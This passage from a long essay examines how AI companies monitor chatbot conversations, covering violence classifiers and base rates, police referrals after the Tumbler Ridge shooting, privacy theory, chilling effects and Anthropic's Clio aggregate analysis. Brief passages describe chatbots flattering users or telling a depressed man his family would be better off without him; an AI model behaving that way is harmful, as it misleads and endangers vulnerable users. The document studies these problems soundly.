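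OpenAI has since announced some milder measures. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone fixates on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. OpenAI did not define the warning signs it will look for. A crime novelist flagged by mistake might lose a day's work, which is much less serious than a mistaken police report.

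### Why most flags can be wrong

Violent attackers, like planned break-ins, are so rare that even an accurate classifier mostly flags harmless people. The numbers in this example are hypothetical.

Suppose that 100 of one billion users are dangerous. A classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else. Human reviewers then keep 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones.

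| Stage | Dangerous users still flagged | Harmless users still flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the classifier | 90 | About 100,000 | 0.09% |
| After human review | 81 | About 1,000 | 7.5% |

The classifier correctly clears 99.99% of harmless users, but only about one in 1,100 of the users it flags is dangerous. Human review removes most of the false flags, but about 12 of every 13 users who remain flagged are still harmless. The system also misses 19 of the 100 dangerous users, ten at the classifier and nine at the review.

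A further investigation that kept 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones would leave about 73 dangerous users and 50 harmless ones. Most reports to the police would then be correct, but the company would miss 27 dangerous users instead of 19. This calculation assumes that the checks make mistakes independently, but a reviewer who reads the same conversation as the classifier may also mistake a dark joke for a threat.

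The result changes a lot with the assumptions. If 1,000 users were dangerous instead of 100, about 45% of the flags left after human review would be correct. If reviewers instead kept 10% of the false positives rather than 1%, less than 1% of the remaining flags would be correct.

Knowing how often reviewers are right about a flag is much harder than paying for the reviews. At 15 minutes each, 100,000 flags would take 25,000 hours, or about 13 full-time reviewers for a year, which a large company could easily pay for.

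### What a company would have to measure

To replace these invented numbers with real ones, a company would need to record how many accounts its classifier flags, how many of those flags reviewers uphold, and what the police find after each referral. It should break the results down by language and type of threat, because a classifier may misclassify slang or song lyrics more often in one language than in another.

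Missed cases are harder to count. Checking a random sample of unflagged users would not work, because even a sample of a million would include on average only 0.1 of the dangerous people in the example. The company could instead start from known attacks and arrests, and check whether the person had an account and, if so, the outcome at each stage of the process.

Some outcomes would remain ambiguous even then. If the police visit a man who then hurts nobody, the visit may have prevented an attack, or he may never have intended one.

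### Child abuse images

More figures are available for child sexual abuse material. US law requires a company that learns of such material on its service to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to the police. The law doesn't require companies to search for it, and referrals about violence aren't compulsory. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC for January to June 2026, about 700 a day.

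Hash-matching finds only known images, so companies also use classifiers to estimate whether a new image shows abuse. OpenAI (2026) released a new classifier on 16 November with a model card describing its training, performance and limits. OpenAI estimates that the classifier flags 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). An image it flags would then be about twice as likely to show abuse as one flagged by the existing tool.

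Two outside companies also tried the classifier. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as new abuse material, while at invideo AI only one in four flagged cases led to a ban. Flagged chats are harder to check than images, because a reviewer can usually verify an image by looking at it but can't verify a user's intentions by reading a chat.

The classifier also works much worse for some children than for others. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that it caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5–90.3% for other groups. They praise OpenAI for publishing the gap and want it to investigate the cause. Other developers publish no model cards for their classifiers, so nobody can tell whether theirs do better. An overall average would have hidden this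 gap, and could hide a similar one in a classifier for violent threats.

False positives can do serious harm. In 2022 the New York Times reported on a father who had photographed his small son's groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google did not restore the account.

OpenAI now also uses warnings. When someone tries to find abusive material through ChatGPT, the company removes the conversation, pauses the account for 24 hours and directs the person to specialist help. Repeated attempts can lead to longer restrictions, closure of the account or a report to the authorities.

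### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers. About a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, but management decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. OpenAI banned the account. The company later said it had not seen the credible or imminent planning that its rules required for a referral to the police, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect* (2026).

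On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) reports that she then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself. After learning of the attack, OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP).

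OpenAI's vice-president of global policy wrote to Canadian ministers on 26 February that the company had already made its referral criteria more flexible and would have reported the account under the new criteria (O'Leary, 2026). After the attacker's name became public, the company discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, despite a system meant to catch banned users who return. It promised to improve that system, set up direct contacts with the Canadian police and regularly review the thresholds its automated tools use to detect violence.

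The second account shows the weakness of banning someone dangerous. The person can open another account or use another company's chatbot, and nobody outside the first company knows there was a warning.

O'Leary's letter suggests that OpenAI loosened its criteria before the attack. If so, OpenAI might have caught this case by applying the new criteria to people it had already banned. This requires keeping banned users' flagged conversations for months or years, which is one of the better arguments for retaining a small set of data for a long time. Such a review would also mean reopening the files of many people who had done nothing since their bans.

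Sam Altman apologised to Tumbler Ridge in April. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Fortune, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town*, 2026). By 2 September, victims' families had filed seven lawsuits in California. That day, teachers, students and a principal who were at the school during the attack began filing 30 more. They allege that OpenAI knew of the planned attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). The province sued OpenAI on 21 September, claiming that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026).

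That is possible, but nobody can be sure. Almost eight months passed between the ban and the attack, and the police could have acted only on what they found, and only as far as the law allowed. It is also easier to pick out the one account that mattered after the attack than before it. To judge the June decision fairly, a court would want to know how many similar accounts OpenAI banned around that time, and how many of those users went on to hurt someone.

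Another lawsuit, filed against OpenAI in April 2026 by a user's former girlfriend, alleges that a human reviewer restored a dangerous man's account. According to the complaint, OpenAI's automated system flagged the user in August 2025 for activity involving mass-casualty weapons and deactivated his account. The next day, a member of the safety team decided this was a mistake and restored it, even though his chats named people he was stalking. If this account is accurate, the human review made things worse by reversing a correct decision. *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the account suspended until a hearing in May.

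### Prosecutions after company reports

Darren Zhou, an analyst at Goldman Sachs, used ChatGPT to plan the murder of his former girlfriend, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI. CNN Chile's *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia*, which carries a report by the news agency EFE based on court documents, describes his plea deal in Palm Beach County, Florida. The charges included cyberstalking and threatening to kill or injure someone. The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* reports that he had also called and texted her repeatedly, that he lost his job after the arrest, and that he pleaded guilty to all three charges. In August 2026 he received eight years' probation, with two years of electronic monitoring and a ban on contacting her, and avoided prison and a felony record.

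This case is good evidence that a referral can identify a real threat. Investigators also had calls and texts to check outside ChatGPT. But because the defendant pleaded guilty, no trial tested how much the chats would have proved by themselves.

The case against Carli Michelle Heller appears to rest more heavily on what she typed. The police arrested her in Bonita Springs, Florida, after she allegedly told Claude about a plan to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, cites the local broadcaster WINK News for the details. Anthropic's software flagged the chats, an employee read them, and the company judged the threat credible and informed the police. Prosecutors charged Heller with making a written threat of violence, a second-degree felony. The sheriff told reporters that Heller admitted using Claude like a "diary".

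That remark suggests that she didn't expect anyone to read the chats, but it doesn't settle whether she was dangerous. People write down violent thoughts they would never act on, though some attackers have written their plans in diaries. Florida's law on written threats covers messages sent in a way that lets another person see them, so a court may have to decide whether a private chat qualifies because the company's staff can open it. As of early October 2026, Heller had been charged but not convicted.

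### OpenAI's 200 referrals

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 law enforcement referrals between July and September. That is over two a day, or about one for every 4.5 million of ChatGPT's 900 million users. Governments made 146 requests for the content of users' data in the first six months of the year, so OpenAI may now volunteer information about users more often than governments ask for their conversations.

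Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not reveal which countries or agencies received the reports, how many concerned a specific person, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. Bot Mutiny adds that OpenAI did not say how many accounts it banned or paused. Without the police findings, readers cannot tell whether the referrals prevented 200 attacks or included only a handful of real threats among many mistakes.

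OpenAI claims that referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and cites two news reports. One concerns a farmer in Brazil, aged 36, who allegedly talked to ChatGPT for two months about killing his son, a boy of eight, and attacking the police. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

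If those 54 days were continuous, the arrest took place around 20 June, so the referral came before the third quarter and is not one of the 200. More importantly, the lawyer objects that OpenAI handed over only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If true, this is serious, because the same words can mean different things in a role-play that the chatbot has encouraged and in a plan the user brought to it. A company that reports someone should send enough of both sides of the conversation for investigators to tell the difference.

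OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and a new one every six months. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to including referrals by country, the number of bans or error rates for age prediction.

### Estimating age and suicide risk

OpenAI also estimates whether users are under 18, even if they have broken no rule. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT*, its age prediction system uses signals such as when they use ChatGPT, how long they have had the account and the age they gave at signup. If the system classifies someone as a minor, ChatGPT restricts graphic violence, sexual role-play, depictions of self-harm and some other content. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the system now keeps checking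 new signals and can move users into the teen version later.

OpenAI's October announcement included no figures on how many users' ages the system misjudges. If ChatGPT has 800 million adult users, every percentage point of error affects eight million of them. Most would suffer only inconvenience. Adults can correct the mistake by giving evidence of their age to Persona, an age verification company, so a wrong guess leads to the collection of more personal data. If the system mistakes a child for an adult, the child goes without the protections.

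Parents can link their account to a teenager's. They can't read the teenager's chats, but OpenAI may alert them if its system and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress. Since July 2026 they also get an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence.

The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group, tested the distress alerts with simulated children in crisis. The alerts failed in almost all cases, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). The group is helping Oregon with a lawsuit against OpenAI, and its test cases may not resemble ordinary use. Still, such consistent failure suggests that parents should not rely on the alerts. The test did not measure false alarms, which can also do harm. Even a correct alert could endanger a teenager if a violent parent is causing the distress.

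Talk of suicide is far more common than planned mass violence, so suicide flags should be correct more often. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, or 1.2 million of 800 million, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If a classifier flagged all of these users and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else, about 60% of its flags would be correct.

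Recognising that someone is talking about suicide is much easier than predicting what they will do. In 2019 Bradley Belsher and colleagues reviewed models that clinicians and health systems had developed to predict suicide. For most of the models that predicted deaths, 1% or fewer of the people flagged went on to die by suicide. A flag this unreliable can justify showing someone a crisis line, because an unnecessary offer of help does little harm, but it is a poor basis for sending the police.

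### Whether companies should report users

The case for reporting is strongest when a company has learned of a specific threat and nobody else knows about it. If it stays silent, the intended victim can't take precautions and the police can't investigate. A mistaken report usually does much less harm than a death, so some errors may be worth accepting. In the base-rate example, one in 13 reports concerns a person who is dangerous, and many people would accept 12 unnecessary visits by polite and careful officers to stop one killing.

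Police visits to flagged users may turn deadly. US police killed about 120 people in March 2026, including a man in Columbus, Ohio, whom a caller had described as irate and armed. Very few police encounters end in death, but officers who have read about a planned shooting will expect a gun, and a frightened or mentally ill person may react badly to them.

Someone could also trigger a police report on purpose by using a stolen login or a borrowed, unlocked phone to type threats into a victim's account. People already do something similar when they make hoax emergency calls to send armed officers to someone's home. Reviewers should check for a new device or an abrupt change in behaviour before assuming the account holder wrote the threats.

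Reporting may also stop people from seeking help. A man with violent thoughts who wants to control them may say nothing if he expects the police to hear about it, which could make an attack more likely.

Supporters of reporting often compare AI companies with therapists, who in many US states have a duty to protect people their patients threaten. The best-known case began in 1969, when Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at a University of California clinic that he planned to kill a young woman. The psychologist informed the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her two months later. In 1976 California's Supreme Court ruled in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* that a therapist in this position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

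The comparison works well for a case like Zhou's, in which a trained person has read a serious threat against someone identifiable. Whether the threat reached that reader in a clinic or through a chatbot makes little difference to the victim. The case also shows that calling the police isn't always enough, and a company that knows who is in danger should consider how to warn them.

The analogy is weaker for the rest of the monitoring system. A therapist knows the patient, can ask what he meant, and can see him again or arrange hospital care, while a reviewer usually has only text and cannot interview its author. Therapists also don't scan a billion people's words for threats, so they face far fewer false positives than in the example. In California, the duty now applies when a patient makes a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim, whereas OpenAI may report a user who has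 named no target.

Therapists' duty to warn is also an exception to a strong general duty of confidentiality. AI companies owe their users no comparable confidentiality, as the court rulings on privilege show. If they adopt only the duty to warn, users risk being reported without getting the privacy that encourages patients to speak openly.

There is some evidence that a duty to warn can backfire even in therapy. Griffin Edwards (2014) compared US states that adopted duty-to-warn laws at different times and estimated that a mandatory duty raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may have stopped confiding in therapists, or therapists may have avoided patients who seemed dangerous. This is one study, and other differences between the states could explain part of the result, but it is a reason to doubt that more reporting always saves lives.

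Companies could copy therapists, who normally explain the limits of confidentiality before treatment begins. A chatbot could tell new users in plain words that staff may read flagged conversations and report serious threats to the police. Some people with violent plans would then keep them to themselves, but people who treat the chatbot as a private diary would know that staff may read what they write.

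## Consent, self-censorship and unequal burdens

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether his tiredness and loss of interest could be depression. No classifier flags the chat, nobody steals it and no employee opens it. The company keeps it for three years with several hundred of his other chats, and its software scans them from time to time. Philosophers have given several reasons to think that keeping and scanning his chats may still wrong him. If it does, companies can't make long-term monitoring acceptable just by improving their security and the accuracy of their flags.

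### What could be wrong with harmless observation

A long-standing view holds that privacy is control over information about oneself. In its best-known version, published in 1967, the American legal scholar Alan Westin described privacy as people's claim to decide when, how and how far others learn about them. On this view, the man has no complaint if he knew the company would keep his question and he could have refused. If he thought the question disappeared when he closed the window, the company made a decision that was his to make, even if nobody ever reads the chat. The view works less well for people he mentions. If he writes about his wife's drinking, he can't consent on her behalf.

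The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed a different theory, contextual integrity, in which information should flow by the norms of the setting where someone shared it. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu et al., 2025) lists five features of a flow: the type of information, the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, and the terms on which it passes, called the transmission principle. If the man described his symptoms to a doctor, the recipient would be a clinician bound by medical confidentiality. With the chatbot, the recipient is a technology company whose terms may let it use his symptoms to improve a product. If he spoke to the chatbot as he would to a doctor, this flow breaks the norms he relied on. But someone who thinks of a chatbot as a search engine would expect it to keep a log, and the theory does not settle which comparison is right for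 such a new product.

Republican philosophers, named after the Roman republic and not a political party, worry about unchecked power. Horder (2021), in *Criminal Law and Republican Liberty*, summarises the view of its leading defender, Philip Pettit, that people are truly free only if they do not depend on others' forbearance to avoid interference. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, calls this kind of subjection domination and explains it by starting with particular choices. The man's choice to ask about depression is an example. Roberts (2015), in *A republican account of the value of privacy*, applies the idea to people who have lost privacy but suffer no interference, including those who never find out about the loss. The man is in this position because the company could use what it knows about his mood to sell him things or keep him talking, and he is relying on it not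 to.

One objection is that everyone depends on other people's restraint. A neighbour could break the man's windows, and his doctor could gossip. Republicans can reply that the law punishes the neighbour and that the doctor could lose her licence, so neither can act with impunity. Their case against the company therefore depends on how well courts, regulators and competitors constrain it. *Surveillance, freedom and the republic* argues that the traditional republican remedies are no longer enough against surveillance, and proposes stronger privacy and a dedicated "antipower" to counter it. For chatbots, this antipower might be an outside body with the right to inspect what companies do with stored conversations.

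The disagreement is sharpest if the man reads every rule and agrees to it. On the first view, he has no grounds for complaint because he has exercised control. A republican could still object that the man depends on the company's goodwill as much as he did before he agreed.

Tran and colleagues asked 300 US ChatGPT users to rate 30 short scenarios each, in which someone shared their chats with an organisation. Consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying details made the sharing more acceptable. The type of recipient (a hospital or a big technology company) and the purpose (research or advertising) made no detectable difference. This result fits the control view better than the idea that a chat about depression belongs with clinicians. However, the respondents may have regarded every recipient as an outsider, and a survey of opinions can't settle what companies ought to do.

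### Whether users know and can refuse

Consent can justify monitoring only if users know what they are agreeing to. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a mid-2024 survey of 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least weekly. It found that 53.8% did not know whether companies could use their data to improve a model, and another 10.5% believed that companies did not. Only 14.1% knew they could opt out.

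Awareness still looks poor two years later. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 US adults in June 2026, 53% did not know or were unsure that most chatbots train on conversations by default. Only a quarter knew that the authorities could subpoena chats. DuckDuckGo sells privacy and runs a rival chatbot service, so it stands to gain from such results. Its sample also included people who don't use AI, but a third of the active AI users knew none of six basic facts about how companies store, review and disclose chats.

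The rules are also hard to find. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They needed at least six documents to work out OpenAI's practices, and in nearly every case the main privacy policy left out practices that a secondary page disclosed. All six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. The researchers found no clear way to opt out in Amazon's or Meta's policies.

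Opting out of training does not stop safety checks or the storage they involve. Anthropic never trains on chats in Claude's Incognito mode, for example, but it has separate rules for keeping flagged conversations. King and colleagues conclude that every developer appears to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks, although their comparison lists Anthropic, Google and Microsoft as deleting chats periodically.

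People who use chatbots for emotional support seem to care more about deleting chats and staying anonymous than about opting out of training. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), those two options did the most to make people willing to use a chatbot, and a training opt-out was much less effective. Only 14% of the participants who saw the opt-out had ever used one in an emotional conversation, and many were confused about how training works. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), about half of the interviewees wanted to know who could access their conversations, and one wanted an independent check that companies deleted chats as promised.

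The man can refuse monitoring by not asking, which is a real choice if he has a doctor he trusts and can afford to see. But in the DuckDuckGo survey, 32% of AI users said they had told a chatbot something they had kept from a friend, relative, colleague, doctor or therapist. Some of them may not discuss these things with anyone if they avoid monitored chatbots.

Continued use also does not show that people accept the terms. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, 82% of respondents called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, and respondents on average doubted that their chats would stay private, yet 47% had discussed health with ChatGPT. They may have judged the help worth the risk, or they may have given up on privacy. Malwarebytes' *90% of people don't trust AI with their data* reports that 63% of respondents felt resigned to their personal data already being out there, down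 from 74% a year earlier.

### One agreement for many years

Even well-informed consent becomes outdated as the product changes. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) tracked the policies of providers around the world and found that companies often changed them when launching new products. Some providers also replaced references to particular regulations with broader phrases, which makes it harder for users to tell which protections apply.

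IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* points out that when a chatbot's memory feature builds a profile from months or years of chats, the company gains new material for training, human review and advertising, and creates another store of data that a court can demand or a thief can copy. If the man asked about depression before his chatbot had a memory, he could not have agreed to let it build a profile of his moods.

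A company that changes its terms could apply the new ones only to new conversations, unless the user agrees to include old ones. It would have to record which terms cover each chat, a modest technical burden. Asking for fresh consent before every small change would probably work less well, because people who see many such requests often learn to click through them. Asking again only when the company wants to use old chats for a new purpose, such as advertising, would make more sense.

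### Whether monitoring changes what people ask

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful speech or inquiry because they think someone may be watching. If the man decides not to ask about depression for this reason, monitoring has harmed him even if no one has collected anything he wrote. This harm is difficult to measure because unasked questions leave no record.

The best-known evidence comes from Wikipedia. In June 2013, Edward Snowden revealed large-scale internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as "dirty bomb", from January 2012 to August 2014. Average views fell 19%, from about 2.78 million a month before the disclosures to 2.25 million afterwards.

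A simple comparison of averages could mistake a gradual decline for a sudden one, so Penney also fitted this model:

Y = β₀ + β₁ × t + β₂ × A + β₃ × s + ε

- Y is the total number of views in a month, and β₀ is the starting level.
- t is the number of the month, so β₁ is the trend before the disclosures.
- A is 0 before the disclosures and 1 afterwards, so β₂ is the immediate jump or drop.
- s counts the months since the disclosures, so β₃ is the change in the trend.
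- ε is the variation that the model does not explain.

With all 48 articles included, views immediately dropped by 995,085, about a third of the May 2013 total, and the trend did not change significantly. But wars in Gaza had caused two huge spikes in views of the article on Hamas. Without that article, the drop was 693,617 views, or 24%, and the trend changed from a rise of 41,421 views a month to a fall of 26,092 a month. Views of English Wikipedia as a whole also fell by 15% at that point, so Penney attributes only about ten percentage points of the drop to something beyond the general decline.

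Penney also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring online activity. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). This is higher than their ratings on the other questions but still below the midpoint, which suggests that some people, but not most, would avoid the topics.

Critics have found serious problems with the traffic figures. *Recent research* (2017), in Wikipedia's community newspaper The Signpost, notes that Penney counted only desktop views while readers were moving to phones. That gradual shift could explain a downward trend, though not a sudden drop. It also makes Penney's comparison with Wikipedia as a whole less reliable, because the Wikipedia-wide figures covered all platforms.

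The most detailed criticism came from a lawsuit in which Wikipedia's parent organisation used an analysis by Penney to challenge NSA surveillance. In *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, Salzberg (2019), a statistician working for the US Justice Department, objected that article views had peaked in April 2013 and begun to fall in May, before the disclosures. The Boston Marathon bombing that April may have caused the peak. Salzberg also argued that the comparison articles had followed a different pattern even before June, and that adding up very different articles made the result look more certain than it was. Data up to 2018 showed no long-term decline, even after a correction for mobile views.

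Both experts worked for a party to the case, but the timing problem remains whichever of them one trusts. The disclosures can't have caused a fall in May, though they may have deepened it in June. Penney's data are therefore compatible with a short-lived chilling effect but give little support to a lasting one. Penney also cites a study by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, which found that Google searches for privacy-sensitive terms fell by about 5%. Their finding gives some support to a small effect, although it concerns government surveillance, which people may fear more than a company's software.

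There is little direct evidence on self-censorship with chatbots. The closest study, *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (Song, Lee et al., 2026), surveyed 245 people in South Korea, mostly ChatGPT users, who shared an account with others, and interviewed 36. Many interviewees wrote more politely, avoided personal subjects or deleted chats because another person might look. Some opened a separate free account for private questions. Their fear was realistic, since 30 of the 36 admitted to reading other people's conversations. But the observers were relatives, colleagues or strangers splitting the bill, and people may care more about being read by a relative than by a company's classifier. The study also had no comparison group of people with private accounts.

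Other studies record people's worries or habits more than their decisions not to ask something. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), nine participants feared that the government could see their conversations about reproductive health, and some thought a question about abortion might be flagged. Of the users Grosse and Ebert surveyed, 22.3% always removed sensitive details at work and 13% always did so in their free time. Removing a name can be a sensible precaution, and the person still gets an answer.

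Some evidence points the other way. *Disclose with Care* (2026), an experiment with 188 people, found that participants tended to reveal too much when a chatbot interviewed them on a sensitive topic. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of US adults now use chatbots, substantially more than in 2024, and about a quarter use them daily. These figures are hard to reconcile with the Malwarebytes survey, in which 43% said they had stopped using ChatGPT over privacy, unless its respondents were unusually worried. But growing use doesn't rule out a chilling effect, because overall use could rise while some people avoid asking about sensitive topics such as depression.

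A developer could settle much of this by showing a random group of users a prominent notice that staff may read flagged chats, then comparing what they ask with what other users ask. Suppose 2% of users normally ask about depression in a given month and the notice lowers this to 1.8%. The study would need about 73,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily run a study of this size, but it would be nearly impossible for outside researchers. The experiment itself might also put some people off asking for help.

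### Who bears more of the burden

The case that users consented is weakest for children. King and colleagues note that children can't legally consent to having their chats used for training, yet under the policies in place in 2025, four of the six developers appeared to include them. Microsoft excluded users it knew to be under 18, Anthropic did not allow under-18s at all, and Google required teenagers to opt in. Someone who starts using a chatbot at 13 could have five years of stored conversations before they are old enough to consent. Children may also have to worry about being observed at home. One mother told Song and colleagues that she had read what her son wrote in their shared account after he was scolded, and wished she hadn't.

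Employees may be unable to refuse monitoring if their job requires them to use the employer's chatbot. If an employee asks about depression from a work account, the people who can open the log may also decide on that employee's promotion. *73% Fear Their AI Prompts Going Public*, a survey of just over 1,000 people by the marketing site Exploding Topics, found that only 22.2% of those who used AI at work were uncomfortable with employer oversight. Most people may reasonably not mind if their boss sees how they draft emails. The average is little guide to the views of the minority with an illness or a grievance to hide, who have the most to lose.

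People in crisis tend to leave the most revealing records. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) examined conversations with companion chatbots. Of those in which users disclosed a lot about themselves, 60.8% involved emotional distress, 18% suicidal thoughts and 17.5% substance use. Conversations with little disclosure were more often about philosophy or everyday work stress. Applying the same monitoring rule to all users therefore exposes someone in distress much more than someone planning a holiday, and the person in distress is more likely to be flagged. Some users also have a particular reason to prefer a machine to a person. One respondent to a 2026 survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, also titled *The Rise of AI Companions*, rarely tells anyone about being autistic and uses AI to plan replies to people.

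For dissidents, the main danger is what a government might do with the record. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025), which presents a mathematical model of how people respond to surveillance and punishment, cites a study of Twitter users in Hong Kong who deleted or restricted their accounts, removed old posts and moved away from political subjects after a new national security law. The law increased both the punishment and the risk of attention, so the study can't isolate the effect of being watched, but it shows that old records become more dangerous when the law changes. A chat that was harmless when typed may be evidence three years later, so dissidents have a stronger reason than most people to want early deletion.

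Classifiers can also treat speakers of some dialects unfairly. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers for offensive language were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if an African American wrote it. The classifiers had learned from human labels that already had this bias. These were older systems for social media, and developers don't publish comparable error rates for the classifiers that monitor chatbots. If the bias persists, reviewers open more conversations from speakers of the affected dialects, and developers keep those conversations longer, even when reviewers dismiss every flag.

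### The ethical case for monitoring

Chatbots can harm people even when nobody monitors the conversations. A chatbot might tell a man with depression that he is just lazy, or agree with him that his family would be better off without him. He may believe it and see no reason to complain. If the company doesn't keep and examine any conversations, the chatbot may give the same answer to thousands of other people before anyone notices.

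Some of these harms are visible only across many users. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran an automated analysis of more than three million conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. They found that very heavy use was associated with signs of dependence, and that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content. This doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the dependence, since lonely people may use it more. But complaints would probably not have revealed the pattern, because people who depend on a chatbot are unlikely to report their dependence as a problem.

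Warning users about the risk is less intrusive than monitoring, but it may not protect them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,800 people discussed a dispute they had been in with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Some saw a warning about flattery, and some also read about the harm it can do. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not its influence on how right they felt or whether they wanted to make amends. The friend or partner in the dispute can't report the problem either, because they never see the conversation.

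Defenders of monitoring can also use the theories that critics rely on. Hospitals review patients' records to catch dangerous treatment, so clinical norms permit some observation. A company that can shape millions of people's moods, with nobody able to check the results, has the kind of power that republican political theorists fear. Less monitoring would leave that power in place and make it harder to see.

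This argument strongly supports examining how chatbots affect people, but it gives much less support to keeping the man's name attached to his question for three years. Phang and colleagues, unlike Project Lily, found their pattern without having people read the conversations. The republican version of the argument also calls for outsiders to be able to check the findings, since a company that profits from heavy use has a reason to overlook the harm it does.

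## Studying use in aggregate without exposing individuals

Several developers now have systems that analyse conversations without people reading them, as Phang and colleagues did, and report only on large groups of conversations. A company can then learn how many people ask about depression without its staff learning that a particular person did. How well this protects that person depends on how the company produces the reports and how often it publishes them.

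### How Clio works

The best-documented of these systems is Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Clio*. It has five main steps:

1. Claude reads each conversation in a random sample and answers a question about it, such as what the user wants done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
2. A program turns the answers into embeddings and groups those with similar meanings.
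3. The program drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. Claude reads some of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. Claude rates each description for privacy, and Clio removes any that could identify someone.

Analysts see the titles, descriptions and sizes of the groups, but not the conversations. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024. Human review of the same number would cost over $800,000, based on Project Lily's estimated cost of about $8 per review.

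To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on known subjects in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct one of 20 broad subjects. On a similar set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, it got 84% right.

The team also had a model rate the privacy of 5,000 real conversations at each stage, from 1 to 5. About 10% of the raw conversations contained details that could identify a person or a small group. That share fell to about 1.5% after the first summary, and no group description scored below 4. The rating model was 98% accurate on 1,237 test examples. These are good results for ordinary conversations, but Claude both removes private details and checks for them, so it may miss the same detail twice. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the layers could fail together.

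### What Anthropic has used it for

Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, but Clio grouped similar requests from many accounts together. It also showed which harmless conversations the company's safety classifiers often flagged, including requests for help with CVs and questions about combat in Dungeons & Dragons.

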